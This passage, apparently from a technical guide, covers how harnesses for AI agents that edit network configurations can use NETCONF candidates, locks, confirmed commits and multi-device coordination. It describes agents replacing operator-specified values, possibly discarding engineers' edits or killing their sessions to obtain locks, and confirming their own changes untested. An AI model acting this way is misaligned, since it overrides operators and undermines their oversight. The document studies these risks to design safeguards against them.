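A second tool, `commit_change`, should accept the identifier and no configuration text, so that the agent cannot show a reviewer one change and commit another. The server has to store the proposed change under that identifier without letting it be altered, and refuse the commit if the device's configuration has changed since the proposal in a way that alters the diff.

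The diff should come from the device, or from code that compares the two configurations. A model's summary of its own change will repeat any misunderstanding that led to the change. If the tool had dropped VLANs 10 and 20, the diff would show both removals on each port, though the operator requested neither.

Argument types should be as narrow as the task allows. Zeng and colleagues' VLAN template limits the VLAN number to between 1 and 4094 but accepts any text as a port name. A better tool would also look the port up on the switch and reject arguments that it does not recognise. It should not accept an "extra commands" field, because that would let the agent send free command text again.

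When the tool refuses a call, the error message should name the argument, the value and the reason, and state whether the device changed, as in "sw7 has no port Ethernet1/52; nothing was changed". The message should not suggest picking another port. NetConfArena's agents sometimes replaced values that the operator had specified, and a list of alternatives could encourage the same mistake. When the tool rejects a value that the operator specified, the harness should send the agent back to the operator.

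Finally, repeating a call must be safe. A second call to add VLAN 120 normally changes nothing, but if an engineer has removed the VLAN since the first call, a delayed repeat would put it back. The server should therefore record the outcome of each commit under its `change_id` and, if the same commit arrives again, return that record without touching the device. It should also report when a commit is still in progress, so that an agent whose connection dropped does not propose the same change again.

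## Preparing a change in a candidate configuration

A tool such as `propose_vlan` needs somewhere to hold a change while software checks it and a person reads the diff. NETCONF's candidate configuration can serve this purpose. It is an optional capability, and devices that support it advertise it when a session opens.

### From lock to commit

Enns and colleagues define the operations, which a harness can run in this order:

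1. Lock: the harness locks the running and candidate configurations, and the device then refuses changes from anyone else, including engineers at the command line.
2. Edit: one or more `edit-config` operations change the candidate.
3. Validate: the device checks the complete candidate.
4. Compare: the harness reads both configurations and works out the diff.
5. Commit or discard: a commit makes the whole candidate the running configuration, or changes nothing if the device cannot apply all of it. Discarding resets the candidate to match the running configuration.
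6. Unlock: the harness releases both locks.

If the session holding the candidate's lock ends, the device releases the lock and discards any uncommitted edits. This helps when an agent stalls partway through a change. With a locked candidate, the NetConfArena agent that ran out of turns after setting up only some of its BGP sessions would have left no partial configuration, provided that the harness closed its session.

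An agent that is refused a lock could destroy an engineer's unfinished work while trying to obtain it. The device will not lock a candidate that already contains somebody's uncommitted edits, and the agent might call `discard-changes` to clear them. If another NETCONF session holds the lock, the error gives that session's number, which the agent could use to end the session with `kill-session`. The harness should prevent the model from calling either operation and report the conflict instead.

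Locks are meant to be short-lived, but agents are slow. The successful RIP run in NetConfArena took 19 turns, including two waits of 30 seconds, and human approval can take hours. If the agent held a lock throughout, an engineer trying to fix an outage would be locked out. The agent can do most of its work without a lock. On devices with the current validation capability, an `edit-config` marked `test-only` checks an edit without applying it. Once the edit is ready and a person has approved the diff, the harness can take the locks, load the edit, check that the diff hasn't changed and commit, all in one tool call. A single call also suits MCP, because a NETCONF lock lasts only as long as the session that took it and MCP no longer has sessions.

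### Merge, replace and delete

Each part of an edit can name an operation that determines how the device combines it with existing data. The default is `merge`.

| Operation | If the data exists | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| `merge` | Combines the new data with it | Adds the new data |
| `replace` | Puts the new data in its place | Adds the new data |
| `create` | Returns the error `data-exists` | Adds the new data |
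| `delete` | Deletes it | Returns the error `data-missing` |
| `remove` | Deletes it | Does nothing |

Suppose a router holds this entry, written in the simplified data model that Enns and colleagues use for their examples:

```
<interface>
  <name>Ethernet0/1</name>
  <mtu>1400</mtu>
  <address>
    <name>192.0.2.1</name>
    <prefix-length>24</prefix-length>
  </address>
</interface>
```

An agent that wants to raise the MTU to 1500 sends the following edit (namespaces omitted):

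```
<interface operation="replace">
  <name>Ethernet0/1</name>
  <mtu>1500</mtu>
</interface>
```

The device replaces the whole entry, so the port loses its address because the agent's edit didn't include it. If the agent reaches the router through that address, the commit also cuts off the agent's session. With `merge`, or with `replace` on the `mtu` line alone, only the MTU would have changed. A client can also set `replace` as the default for an entire edit. The lines above would then become the device's complete configuration.

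Merging has the opposite weakness, because it never removes anything. If an agent changes a port's address by merging in the new one, the old address may stay active alongside it, so the agent has to delete the old address explicitly.

The `create` and `delete` operations are useful to an agent because they fail when its assumptions about the device are wrong, but they also fail when the agent repeats an edit that has already succeeded. The server therefore needs its record of completed changes to distinguish a harmless repeat from a mistaken assumption. The safest design chooses the operation in the tool's code and lets the model use `replace` only on single values.

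### When part of an edit fails

The `error-option` setting controls what the device does when it meets an error partway through an edit:

- `stop-on-error`, the default, ends the operation at the first error, without a promise to undo the parts before it.
- `continue-on-error` processes the remaining parts and reports the error.
- `rollback-on-error` restores the configuration to its state at the start of that `edit-config`, on devices that support this option.

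Suppose an edit removes an old firewall rule and adds a new one, and the device rejects the new rule. If the edit goes straight to the running configuration under the default option, the network may be left with neither rule. In a candidate configuration, the unfinished edit affects no traffic, but it may stay there until the next commit applies it to the running configuration. A commit applies either everything in the candidate or nothing, but the candidate may not contain every change the agent intended.

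The `rollback-on-error` option covers only the `edit-config` that fails, and any earlier edits remain in the candidate, so it is better to put the whole change into one `edit-config`. After an error, the harness should block commits until the agent corrects the edit or the harness discards the candidate. Ordinary code should enforce this rule, because the strongest model in NetConfArena sometimes submitted its work right after an error message. The agent should also avoid several operations on the same node in one edit, such as deleting a setting and creating it again, because NETCONF leaves the result undefined.

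### What validation detects

Validation can find missing settings, references to things that do not exist and other breaches of the data model. However, a device that advertises the validation capability only has to check for syntax errors. Operators can test what a particular device checks by having it validate a candidate with known faults, such as a rule that refers to a nonexistent access list.

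The result also depends on how strict the data model is. Enns and colleagues illustrate `rollback-on-error` with an edit that sets an Ethernet port's MTU to 100,000 bytes, and the server returns "ok". The standard IP model limits the MTU to 16 bits, which would have excluded that value.

Validation would probably not detect the lost address either, because a port is usually allowed to have no address. The diff would show the loss as a removed line.

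### The RIP example

A candidate configuration would have kept only some of the faults in the RIP run described earlier off the network. Liu and colleagues print the full run in their appendix. The router Core connects to Aria through port Ethernet0/0 and to Brick through Ethernet0/1. A fourth router, Eason, connects to both Aria and Brick. All the addresses in the task belong to Core.

RIP measures distance in hops and treats 16 as unreachable. The rules that lengthen distances are called offset lists, and each uses an access list to select its addresses. The agent's first attempt on Core was a batch of three commands:

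```
ip access-list standard P1
permit 1.1.1.0 0.0.0.255
offset-list P1 out 5 Ethernet0/0
```

Core accepted the access list but rejected the offset list, which the agent had entered in the wrong mode. This left a harmless, unused access list in the running configuration, and the agent entered the missing line correctly on its next turn. Nine turns after the first batch, it made a similar error on Eason, where the router accepted another access list but rejected the offset list that was meant to use it.

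The more serious faults came from a batch that Core accepted in full. The agent wanted to stop Eason from reaching 111.111.111.0/24, so it added a second offset list on Core:

```
offset-list P3 out 16 Ethernet0/0
```

Rule P3 silently replaced an earlier rule, P1, on the same port and in the same direction, so Aria went back to reaching 1.1.1.0/24 over the direct link that the agent's task was to avoid. P3 was also on the wrong router, so it cut off Aria instead of Eason. Both faults stayed on the network until the agent removed P3 five turns later.

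The NETCONF rules suggest what a candidate would have changed:

| Fault | On the live command line | With a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Core accepts an access list but rejects its offset list | The running configuration holds half of the change | The running configuration stays unchanged while the agent corrects the edit |
| P3 displaces P1 | P1 stops working on the live network | Validation probably passes, and a commit publishes the fault |
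| P3 is on the wrong router | Aria loses a route and Eason keeps one | Validation passes, and a commit publishes the fault |

The diff might have exposed the displacement, depending on when the agent committed. If P1 was already in the running configuration, the diff would look like this:

```
 router rip
- offset-list P1 out 5 Ethernet0/0
+ offset-list P3 out 16 Ethernet0/0
```

The removed line is a clear warning, but it appears only because P1's offset list was already in the running configuration. If the agent had put both rules into the same candidate before committing, the diff would have shown P3 as a plain addition, and the only trace of the problem would have been an unused access list called P1. Staging a larger change can therefore hide a collision between its parts.

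After the last edit, the harness can guard against this by checking that the candidate still contains every setting the agent submitted and did not later withdraw. The `create` operation could also help if the data model identifies an offset list by its port and direction, because creating P3 would then fail with `data-exists`.

Neither check would have shown that P3 was on the wrong router, because the configuration contained exactly what the agent intended. Finding that error requires testing the resulting routes, in a simulation or on the live network.

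### When several writers share a candidate

Clients of a NETCONF device normally share one candidate configuration. *NETCONF Private Candidates* (Cumming and Wills, 2024) describes how this can cause a client to commit another client's changes. If one client changes setting A in the candidate and a second client changes setting B and commits, both changes go live, although the second client may have had no information about the first client's change.

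When an agent and an engineer share a candidate configuration, either can commit the other's unfinished changes. The agent might commit an engineer's half-written firewall rule along with its own VLAN, or an engineer might commit an edit that the agent was still correcting. A diff taken just before the commit would show the unexpected lines, but without a lock, someone could add more between the diff and the commit.

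RESTCONF can make the problem worse. *RESTCONF Protocol* (Bierman, 2017) specifies that if a device allows edits only through a candidate, each successful RESTCONF edit goes into the candidate, which the device then commits immediately. The commit includes any edits that others have left in the candidate, and it can confirm a timed commit that another client was still testing. In an IETF mailing-list thread, *Comments on draft-lhotka-netconf-restconf-transactions-00*, one participant called the automatic commit "very risky behaviour".

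Locks prevent both accidents. If a NETCONF client holds a lock on the affected configuration, a RESTCONF edit must fail with a conflict error. Cumming and Wills add that the lock has to cover the running configuration too, because someone could otherwise change it directly while the candidate was being prepared. However, locks make unrelated work wait, and RESTCONF clients cannot take them.

NETCONF also has partial locks, which cover only part of the configuration and let other clients edit the rest. However, a commit still applies everyone's edits, and the client taking the lock has to know which other settings its change depends on. An agent could easily lock the access list it was editing and overlook the rules that used it.

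### Private candidates

Cumming and Wills propose giving each session its own candidate. It starts as a copy of the running configuration, much like a branch in a version control system, and a commit merges only that session's changes. Other sessions cannot see or publish them. If the session closes, the device discards any uncommitted changes.

The running configuration may change after the copy is made. In the July 2024 version of the draft, a conflict arises when a client has modified a setting that someone else has since changed in the running configuration. For example, an engineer deletes an interface while an agent edits one of its settings in a private candidate. An ordinary merge would recreate the interface to hold the agent's setting. Under the draft, the server instead marks the conflict, and a new `update` operation brings in changes from the running configuration. A server may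 also run this update automatically, but according to the draft, this can change the candidate without the client being told, in which case an agent would be working from a configuration it had not read.

This kind of conflict detection compares individual settings, so it misses changes that are harmful only in combination. Suppose a site has two links, and an engineer shuts one for repair while an agent shuts the other in its private candidate. The changes affect different settings, so they do not conflict under the draft's definition, and the site loses both links. Private candidates would not have helped in the RIP example either, because one agent wrote both rules.

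The IETF has not finished standardizing private candidates. It adopted the draft in 2023, according to slides by Cumming and Wills (2026), *NETCONF/RESTCONF Private Candidates*. The history of IETF's *NETCONF and RESTCONF Private Candidate Datastores* (2026) includes a note from April about outstanding reviews. A tenth revision, Cumming and Wills (2026), *NETCONF and RESTCONF Private Candidate Datastores*, followed on 24 August and is valid until 25 February 2027. Many devices already have private candidates, but until there is a standard, a harness that works with several vendors will probably need separate code for each.

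### Transaction identifiers

A private candidate protects an agent's edits from other writers, but it does not prevent the stale reads that Zheng and colleagues studied, because an engineer may still change a setting after the agent has read it.

*Transaction ID Mechanism for NETCONF* (Lindblad, 2025) describes an identifier that changes whenever the configuration changes. The client sends the identifier from its last read along with its edit, and the device rejects the edit if the configuration has changed since then. The slides *Transaction ID Mechanism for RESTCONF* (Andersson and Lindblad, 2026) extend the idea to web requests. The server returns the identifier in the HTTP `ETag` header, and the client sends it back in `If-Match` so that the edit is applied only if the identifier still matches.

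If one identifier covered the whole device, an engineer's edit to a port description would block an unrelated routing change. Separate identifiers for parts of the configuration would reduce this problem, but an agent could still miss a relevant change in a part it had not read.

The harness should attach the identifier, because a model might copy the newest one without looking at the configuration that came with it. The harness should also use the identifier from the data the model read. If it fetches a new identifier just before writing, the check will always pass.

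These proposals are also unfinished. In April 2026, the NETCONF draft was in its working group's last call, the final review before a draft leaves the group, and needed another revision. Its October 2025 version expired that same month. The first version of the RESTCONF draft, Lindblad (2026), *Transaction ID Mechanism for RESTCONF*, was an individual proposal that expired on 3 September 2026.

A harness can already get most of the benefit by storing a fingerprint of each part of the configuration that the agent reads. Before committing, the harness takes the locks, reads the same part of the running configuration again and stops if the fingerprint has changed. The locks prevent other edits between this check and the commit.

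### The same edit through four interfaces

The agent's first RIP batch can be treated as a change in three parts, of which the device rejects the third. What remains on the device depends on the interface:

| Interface | After the third part fails | When the network acts on the change |
|---|---|---|
| NETCONF with a candidate | Running configuration unchanged; the first two parts may remain in the candidate | At the commit |
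| NETCONF directly to running | The first two parts may remain active, unless the edit uses `rollback-on-error` | During the edit |
| RESTCONF, three requests | The first two parts remain active | After each successful request |
| gNMI, one request | The device restores its earlier state | Once it has accepted every part |
| Cisco-style command line | The accepted commands remain active | After each accepted command |

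OpenConfig's *gRPC Network Management Interface (gNMI)* treats everything in one `SetRequest` as a transaction, so the device must apply all of it or return to its previous state. Nokia's documentation for SR Linux describes the same behaviour, even when one request mixes two kinds of data model. Zeng and colleagues claim, contrary to the gNMI specification, that the `Set` operation is not transactional across several paths (places in the configuration). Their claim would be correct for a change spread over several requests, because each request is a separate transaction. An agent that calls a tool once per setting would therefore lose this protection, which a tool could preserve by collecting the settings into one `SetRequest`.

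Zeng and colleagues also claim that RESTCONF has no candidate and that every edit takes effect immediately. This is true of the basic protocol from the client's side. Bierman deliberately leaves out separate datastores and locking, and a successful edit becomes active at once. However, the device may use a candidate internally, so a RESTCONF edit can activate someone else's unfinished changes. On devices with a separate startup configuration, the server must also save the change there so that a reboot does not undo it.

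Later extensions narrow the claim further. *RESTCONF Extensions to Support the Network Management Datastore Architecture* (Bjorklund, Schoenwaelder and colleagues, 2019) gives individual datastores their own web addresses and allows servers to offer more than the one it requires. The private candidates draft would let a RESTCONF client edit its own candidate and commit it with a separate request. It is more accurate to say that RESTCONF clients have no candidate by default, and that a harness should not assume one is available.

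gNMI handles errors well, but its `replace` operation can change settings that the client left out. It resets an omitted setting to its default, or deletes it if it has no default. In OpenConfig's example, a client omits a true-or-false setting that was false, and the setting returns to its default of true. If that setting controlled whether a port was enabled, the omission would re-enable a port that an engineer had shut down for repair.

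Deletions in gNMI succeed even if the target does not exist. If an agent tried to delete a nonexistent VLAN 210 instead of VLAN 120, it would get a success message, and VLAN 120 would still be there. gNMI also has no equivalent of `create`, so it would not reject an edit just because it overwrites an existing entry. The harness would have to read the current configuration, work out the diff and check for collisions before it sends the request.

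## Committing a change with a timer that undoes it

Some faults, such as the misplaced rule P3 in the RIP example, pass validation and may appear only on the live network. A confirmed commit applies the change at once but limits how long such a fault can last. If no confirmation arrives in time, the device restores its earlier configuration, even if nobody can reach it.

Despite its name, a "confirmed commit" is one that still needs confirmation, according to a note in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, a list of corrections to the NETCONF standard. The commit that makes the change permanent is called the confirming commit.

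### The rules in NETCONF

Confirmed commit is an optional capability for devices that have a candidate configuration. Under the rules that Enns and colleagues set out, a client starts one by adding `confirmed` to an ordinary commit, and it can choose a timeout in seconds:

```
<commit>
  <confirmed/>
  <confirm-timeout>300</confirm-timeout>
</commit>
```

Without the `confirm-timeout` line, the client has 600 seconds to send a plain `commit` to keep the change. On a device with a separate startup configuration, the client must also save the change there.

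A client can extend the deadline by sending another confirmed commit, which restarts the timer. If it does this 200 seconds into the window above, again with a 300-second timeout, the deadline moves from 300 to 500 seconds after the first commit. If the client finds a fault, it can send `cancel-commit`, and the device restores the earlier configuration immediately.

If the timer runs out after several confirmed commits in a row, the device should return to its state before the first one, according to a clarification that the RFC Editor is keeping for the standard's next revision. In an example from *Confirmed commit* (Bierman, 2013), a client creates a value of 20, changes it to 30, and lets the timer run out. Under the clarification, the device removes the value. An agent that makes three corrections during one window can therefore lose all three.

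A confirming commit may also carry new changes. If an agent notices a mistake during the window, corrects it in the candidate and then confirms, the correction goes live untested, with no timer to undo it. Nokia's router operating system, SR OS, prevents this by not letting follow-up or confirming commits add changes. On other devices, the harness should check that the candidate still matches the running configuration before it confirms, and send any correction as a new confirmed commit.

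### When the session ends or the device restarts

By default, only the session that started a confirmed commit can confirm it. If that session ends for any reason, the device restores the earlier configuration immediately.

This rule can catch out the developer of an MCP server. A simple server might open a NETCONF session for each tool call and close it when the call returns. The commit tool would report success, and the device would undo the change a moment later. The server has to keep the session open between calls or add a persist token to the commit:

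```
<commit>
  <confirmed/>
  <confirm-timeout>300</confirm-timeout>
  <persist>q7-x41-mz</persist>
</commit>
```

The change now survives the loss of the session, and any session that sends the same token as `persist-id` can confirm, extend or cancel it. *Transactions*, IP Infusion's guide to its OcNOS operating system, shows a cancellation that fails without the token and succeeds with it. Killing the original session does not abort the commit. Kent's *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, posted to the NETCONF mailing list, explains that a client can abort a persistent commit only by cancelling it or letting the timer expire. The harness should therefore store the token itself. A model might lose it from its context, and an agent that knows the token could confirm its own change through another tool.

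| Before confirmation | Without a token | With a token |
|---|---|---|
| The session ends | The device restores the earlier configuration at once | The change stays and the timer keeps running |
| The device restarts | It restores the earlier configuration | It may restore the earlier configuration or continue the commit |
| A client wants to confirm or cancel | It must use the original session | It can use any session, with the token |
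| The timer runs out | The device restores the earlier configuration | The device restores the earlier configuration |

The choice after a restart comes from a correction that the RFC Editor verified in 2019. It matters for devices that always restart when their configuration changes, which an engineer describes in a mailing-list message about one of the errata. Without a token, a confirmed commit on such a device could never become permanent. Even with a token, the harness has to read the running configuration after every restart to find out which option the device took.

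### Vendor differences

Junos uses the standard's default timeout of 600 seconds. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* gives a permitted range of 1 to 4,294,967,295 seconds (about 136 years) and notes that a client can postpone the reversal indefinitely by repeating the confirmed commit. An agent that kept doing this could leave a faulty change in place for as long as its harness allowed.

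According to Juniper's *Commit the Configuration*, either `commit` or `commit check` confirms a pending change on Junos, though `commit check` otherwise only checks the candidate configuration for errors. An agent that ran a last syntax check before the timer expired would accidentally make the change permanent. Teldat describes a setting that makes every commit wait for confirmation, but saving the configuration also counts as confirmation. While a timer is running, the harness should block every command that the device accepts as confirmation.

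IOS XR, Cisco's operating system for large routers, has a similar `commit confirmed` command. According to an older guide to the ASR 9000 series, reproduced on ManualsOnline, the trial period can last 30 to 300 seconds, and the router reverts the change unless somebody enters `commit` before it ends. The guide also lists a "best effort" commit, which applies only the valid parts of a change. A harness should not offer this to an agent, because the network would run a change that nobody had proposed. Engineers who connect an agent to existing automation should check that confirmed commits are turned on, because Ansible, a widely used automation tool, leaves them off by default in its IOS XR plugin.

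gNMI gained confirmed commits through an extension. OpenConfig's *gnmi_ext* defines a commit message with an identifier and an action, such as starting a commit or confirming it. The identifier appears to do the same job as NETCONF's persist token, since it lets a client name the commit it wants to confirm. RESTCONF has no official equivalent. YumaWorks' *How to use the confirmed commit procedure in RESTCONF* describes one vendor's own version, which requires a token and waits 300 seconds by default.

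The default timeout can differ even on one device. OcNOS waits 600 seconds over NETCONF but 300 seconds at the command line, according to IP Infusion's *commit*, so a harness should always send an explicit timeout. It is also worth testing the timer on each type of device before an operator relies on it, by making one harmless change and letting the timer expire.

### An agent locks itself out

Suppose an agent updates the access list of addresses that may manage a router. The harness runs at 192.0.2.50. The operator asked the agent to admit 192.0.2.0/26, which covers addresses ending in 0 to 63, but the agent writes /28, which covers only 0 to 15. The router drops every packet from the harness as soon as the new list takes effect.

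The router doesn't notice immediately that the session is dead, because it simply stops hearing from the other end. Assume that it takes 90 seconds to give up on the session, and that the harness set a timeout of 300 seconds:

| Time after commit | Without a token | With a token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The new list blocks the harness | The new list blocks the harness |
| 10 s | The harness's first test gets no answer | The harness's first test gets no answer |
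| 90 s | The router closes the session and restores the old list | The router closes the session but keeps the new list |
| 95 s | The harness reconnects | The harness still cannot connect |
| 300 s | The timer is no longer running | The timer runs out and the router restores the old list |
| 305 s | | The harness reconnects |

The token makes this lockout more than three times as long. The harness has the token but can't reach the device to cancel the commit. If the session had ended because the harness crashed, however, the token would have preserved a sound change until a new session could confirm it. Changes to management access are therefore safer without a token, while a token suits changes that are unlikely to affect the path to the device.

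After reconnecting, the harness should read the running configuration and tell the agent that its change has been undone. Otherwise the agent may build its next edit on an access list that the router has already removed. Similarly, Juniper's *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform* tells the operator to check a device's configuration by hand if the device reverts while disconnected.

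Some devices apply a management access list only when a client opens a connection. If a change to that list blocks the agent, its existing session keeps working and a test over that session passes. The agent is locked out only after it has confirmed the change and disconnected. The harness should therefore open a new session as part of its tests. The harness can then confirm the change over the original session, or over the new one if it used a token.

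### A fault after seven minutes

Now suppose the agent corrects the address range and commits again with the same 300-second timeout. The harness reconnects, its other tests pass, and it confirms the change after 120 seconds. But the new list blocks the packets that the router uses to agree on encryption keys with a branch office. The encrypted tunnel to the branch keeps working until its existing keys expire, 420 seconds after the commit, and then the branch loses its connection.

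The timer can't undo this change because it stopped at 120 seconds, and `cancel-commit` has no effect on a change that a client has already confirmed. Somebody has to diagnose the fault and restore the old list as a new change. Leaving the original timer running would not have helped either, because the router would have restored the old list at 300 seconds and nobody would have found out about the fault.

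To catch the fault, the harness would have needed a timeout longer than 420 seconds and a reason to wait that long before confirming. With the default timeout of 600 seconds and a last test at 500, it could have detected the tunnel failure and cancelled the change. But waiting is impractical for faults that take days to appear. A better test would force the tunnel to renew its keys during the timeout, so the fault would appear while the device can still undo the change by itself.

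### Choosing the timeout

The timeout has to leave enough time for a sound change to pass its tests, and it has to end a lockout before the operator considers the outage too long. In the worst case, the outage also includes the time the network needs to settle after the reversal:

convergence + tests + model delay + approval < timeout ≤ acceptable outage − settling time

Convergence is the time routers take to agree on new routes after a change. Suppose it takes 60 seconds, the tests take 45, and the agent needs four turns of 15 seconds each to read the results and decide. If nobody has to approve the change, the total is 165 seconds. If the operator will accept an outage of 300 seconds and the network needs 60 seconds to settle again, the timeout can be at most 240 seconds. A timeout of 210 seconds would fit and leave 45 seconds for one repeat of the tests.

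Now suppose a person must approve the result, which usually takes ten minutes. The left side rises to 765 seconds, and no timeout satisfies both conditions. The operator can accept a longer outage or reduce the work done while the timer runs. Getting approval before the commit removes 600 seconds and lets the person read the diff without a timer running. Having a program evaluate the tests instead of the agent removes another 60 seconds, which leaves 105.

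The standard default of 600 seconds would be too long for this operator, since a lockout could last eleven minutes including settling time. If the timeout is too short, the device undoes a sound change and may interrupt traffic a second time. On Junos, the lost configuration is easy to recover with `rollback 1` (DeLong, 2022, *junos config commit question*). The harness should apply it through a new confirmed commit, since the tests never finished.

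The harness, not the model, should set the timeout. It should also count extensions towards the limit, because two 210-second windows can leave a fault in place for up to 420 seconds.

### Who should send the confirmation

If a harness offers `commit_change` and `confirm_change` as separate tools, an agent may well call the second as soon as the first succeeds. The timer then protects only against lost contact, because the agent confirms every change that leaves the device reachable. The RIP agent could still reach Core after adding P3, so confirming immediately would have made the fault permanent.

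An agent that runs tests first does better, but if it misunderstands the request, its tests can contain the same mistake. The NetConfArena agent that replaced the operator's 192.168 addresses with its own could have tested its new addresses and found that they worked. The tests should come from the operator's request, ideally before the agent proposes a change, and a program that the agent cannot edit should run them.

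The table applies NetConfArena's results in the best setting to 1,000 changes, again counting a submission as the agent's confirmation. The test program is assumed to pass every correct change and detect three in four faulty ones, a rate invented for illustration.

| Who confirms | Correct and kept | Correct but undone | Faulty but kept | Faulty and undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 731 | 121 | 33 | 115 |
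| Test program | 852 | 0 | 37 | 111 |
| Agent and test program together | 731 | 121 | 8 | 140 |

Using the program's confirmation alone keeps the 121 correct changes that the agent never submitted. It also keeps slightly more faulty changes than the agent does, because the program has to check the 115 unfinished ones that the agent would have left to expire. The program would have to detect about 78% of the faulty changes to keep fewer of them than the agent. Requiring both confirmations keeps the fewest faulty changes, but somebody has to repeat those 121 correct changes. This is probably worthwhile for most production networks.

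The last row may be too optimistic. It assumes that the program detects a fault equally often whether or not the agent has noticed it, but the tests may also miss a fault that is too subtle for the agent to notice. The program matters much more with a weaker agent, whose submissions are wrong more often.

A person can notice problems that no test covers, such as a change to the wrong customer's service. But people are slow and forgetful. DeLong's message quotes an engineer who sets an egg timer whenever he uses a confirmed commit, because otherwise he forgets to confirm and loses his changes. A person is more useful before the commit, and afterwards as someone who can cancel it.

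Juniper's Junos Space platform already separates the writer of a change from its confirmer. It uses confirmed commits by default on devices that support them and runs code to verify each change. If the code returns true, the platform confirms the change. If it returns false, the device reverts to its earlier configuration. If the code doesn't return a result in time, the job fails.

A harness for agents can use the same design and also give the agent a tool that cancels the change. The agent can report that it considers the work finished, but only the harness can send the confirming commit, once the tests have passed. If the agent cancels a sound change by mistake, the operator loses a few minutes.

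### Other people's edits

A reversal restores the whole configuration, including parts that the agent never changed. Suppose an agent starts a 300-second confirmed commit to add a VLAN, and 60 seconds later an engineer adds a firewall rule to stop an attack. If no confirmation arrives, the device restores the configuration from before the agent's commit, which removes both the VLAN and the firewall rule. Junos sends all logged-in users a message after an automatic reversal, but an engineer who has disconnected won't see it.

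Enns and colleagues strongly suggest locks for this reason. The harness has to take them before it edits the candidate and hold them until it has confirmed or cancelled the change. The engineer then gets an error at 60 seconds instead of losing the rule at 300 seconds. Engineers may need to respond to an attack before the remaining four minutes pass, so they also need a way to make the harness cancel the change and release its locks at once.

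In *Questions on Confirmed commit*, Balazs asked what happens if a second operator locks the running configuration and the first operator's timer then runs out. The standard now avoids this conflict by refusing the lock while another session's confirmed commit is pending, but it does not stop the second operator from editing without a lock.

Persist tokens weaken the protection, because a change with a token stays pending after its session ends and its locks are released. In the lockout example, other people could edit the router between the 90-second and 300-second marks and then lose their work. The standard is also unclear about whether a new session could lock the running configuration again during that time.

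A harness that reconnects before the deadline should compare the running configuration with the one it committed. If somebody else has made changes and the agent's change has failed its tests, cancelling the commit would remove both. The harness can instead reset the candidate configuration to match the running one, remove only the agent's lines, and send the result as the confirming commit. This keeps the other person's changes, but it does not work on SR OS, where a confirming commit cannot include changes.

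## Changing several devices at once

A commit on one device is atomic, meaning that it takes effect completely or not at all, but a change across several devices is not. Each device applies its part of the change, runs its own timer, and keeps or undoes that part regardless of what happens on the others.

In an appendix to the NETCONF standard, Enns and colleagues call full transactions across devices "prohibitively expensive", but they explain how a client can reduce the number and length of the periods in which a failure does harm. How much harm a partial failure does depends on the change. If an operator adds a time server to every router and one router fails to respond, the harness can try that router again later. But a virtual private network that exists on only half of its routers is broken, so that change has to succeed on all of them or be reversed on all of them.

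### A VLAN change on three switches

Suppose cameras on switches sw7 and sw8 send video to a recorder on sw9. All of them are in VLAN 20, and the operator wants to move them to VLAN 120. The cameras and the recorder have to move together because, in this network, nothing passes traffic between the two VLANs. The harness runs the single-device steps on all three switches in parallel:

1. Lock the running and candidate configurations on every switch. If one lock fails, release the rest and try again later.
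2. Edit all three candidates.
3. Validate all three. If one fails, discard them all, and no traffic has been affected.
4. Start a confirmed commit on every switch, with a 300-second timeout and a persist token.
5. Test that the recorder receives video from cameras on both sw7 and sw8.
6. Confirm on every switch.
7. Release the locks.

If anything fails before step 6, the harness can cancel all three commits, or let the timers expire if it has lost contact. The risky period lies between the first confirmation and the last. Suppose the harness confirms one switch at a time and loses its connection after the first:

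| Time after commit | sw7 | sw8 | sw9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | VLAN 120, timer running | VLAN 120, timer running | VLAN 120, timer running |
| 100 s | Tests pass | Tests pass | Tests pass |
| 101 s | Confirmed | Timer running | Timer running |
| 102 s | Contact lost | Contact lost | Contact lost |
| 300 s | Keeps VLAN 120 | Returns to VLAN 20 | Returns to VLAN 20 |

The recorder is now back in VLAN 20 with the cameras on sw8, but it can no longer reach the cameras on sw7. The tests passed, and every switch complied with NETCONF.

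The harness may not be able to detect this. If it sent a confirmation to sw8 and got no reply, either the request or the reply could have been lost, and a follow-up message could be lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and no exchange of messages over an unreliable link solves it completely. Databases often deal with it by making each participant wait for the final decision, however long that takes. A switch that waited indefinitely could leave a lockout in place, so it uses a timer to decide without the other switches.

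The harness can still make a split result less likely. Sending all the confirmations at once shortens the risky period from the sum of the delays to roughly the longest one. Confirming while plenty of time remains also helps. In the example, sw8 and sw9 have 198 seconds left when contact fails, and the persist token lets the harness confirm their changes if it reconnects within that time.

Ordinary code should handle this coordination. If an agent called a confirmation tool once for each switch and took 15 seconds per turn, the third confirmation would come 30 seconds after the first. After a partial failure, the harness should report the state of each switch and block further changes to all three. An agent that received only "confirmation failed" might submit the entire change again.

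The problem remains when an agent hands the work to a second agent. Zeng and colleagues point out that A2A, a protocol through which agents pass tasks to each other, has no transaction identifier, distributed lock or common rollback operation. A failed task returns a free-text status message, so the model may have to work out how to undo the parts that succeeded.

### What a controller adds

A controller is software that manages many devices from one place. One example is Cisco's Network Services Orchestrator (NSO). Cisco's *NSO Device Manager* explains that NSO keeps a copy of each device's configuration. NSO splits a network-wide change into the edits each device needs, and people, scripts and agents can submit changes to it.

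NSO validates the complete change before it contacts the devices. According to Cisco's guide to NSO transactions, devices with a candidate configuration then stage their part of the change there, while devices without one activate theirs immediately. If every device accepts, NSO commits the change. If any device rejects its part, NSO discards the staged parts and reverses the active ones. A device without a candidate configuration may therefore handle traffic under the new configuration for a few seconds before NSO reverses it.

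To undo a change on a device that has only a command line, NSO calculates the reverse diff and sends the commands that restore the earlier settings. Cisco warns that recovery may work less well on devices without transactions than over NETCONF. NSO also saves a rollback file for each transaction, so someone can reverse the whole change later without writing commands for every device.

*Network-wide Transactions*, a guide to Nokia's EDA controller, gives an example of a fault that passes validation. A user tries to enable one port on each of three switches, but the port specified for the third, `ethernet-1/99`, does not exist. The device's YANG model does not limit the port number, so a trial run succeeds. When the third switch rejects the change during the real commit, EDA cancels the change on all three. The same would happen if an agent invented a port name, which is much better than leaving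 two switches changed and returning an error.

A controller can also detect conflicts between agents that write to different devices at the same time. NSO checks each transaction against others running in parallel and aborts the transaction if it cannot resolve a conflict. A script then has to submit a new transaction, but an agent should first read the configuration again, because the other change may have made its own unnecessary.

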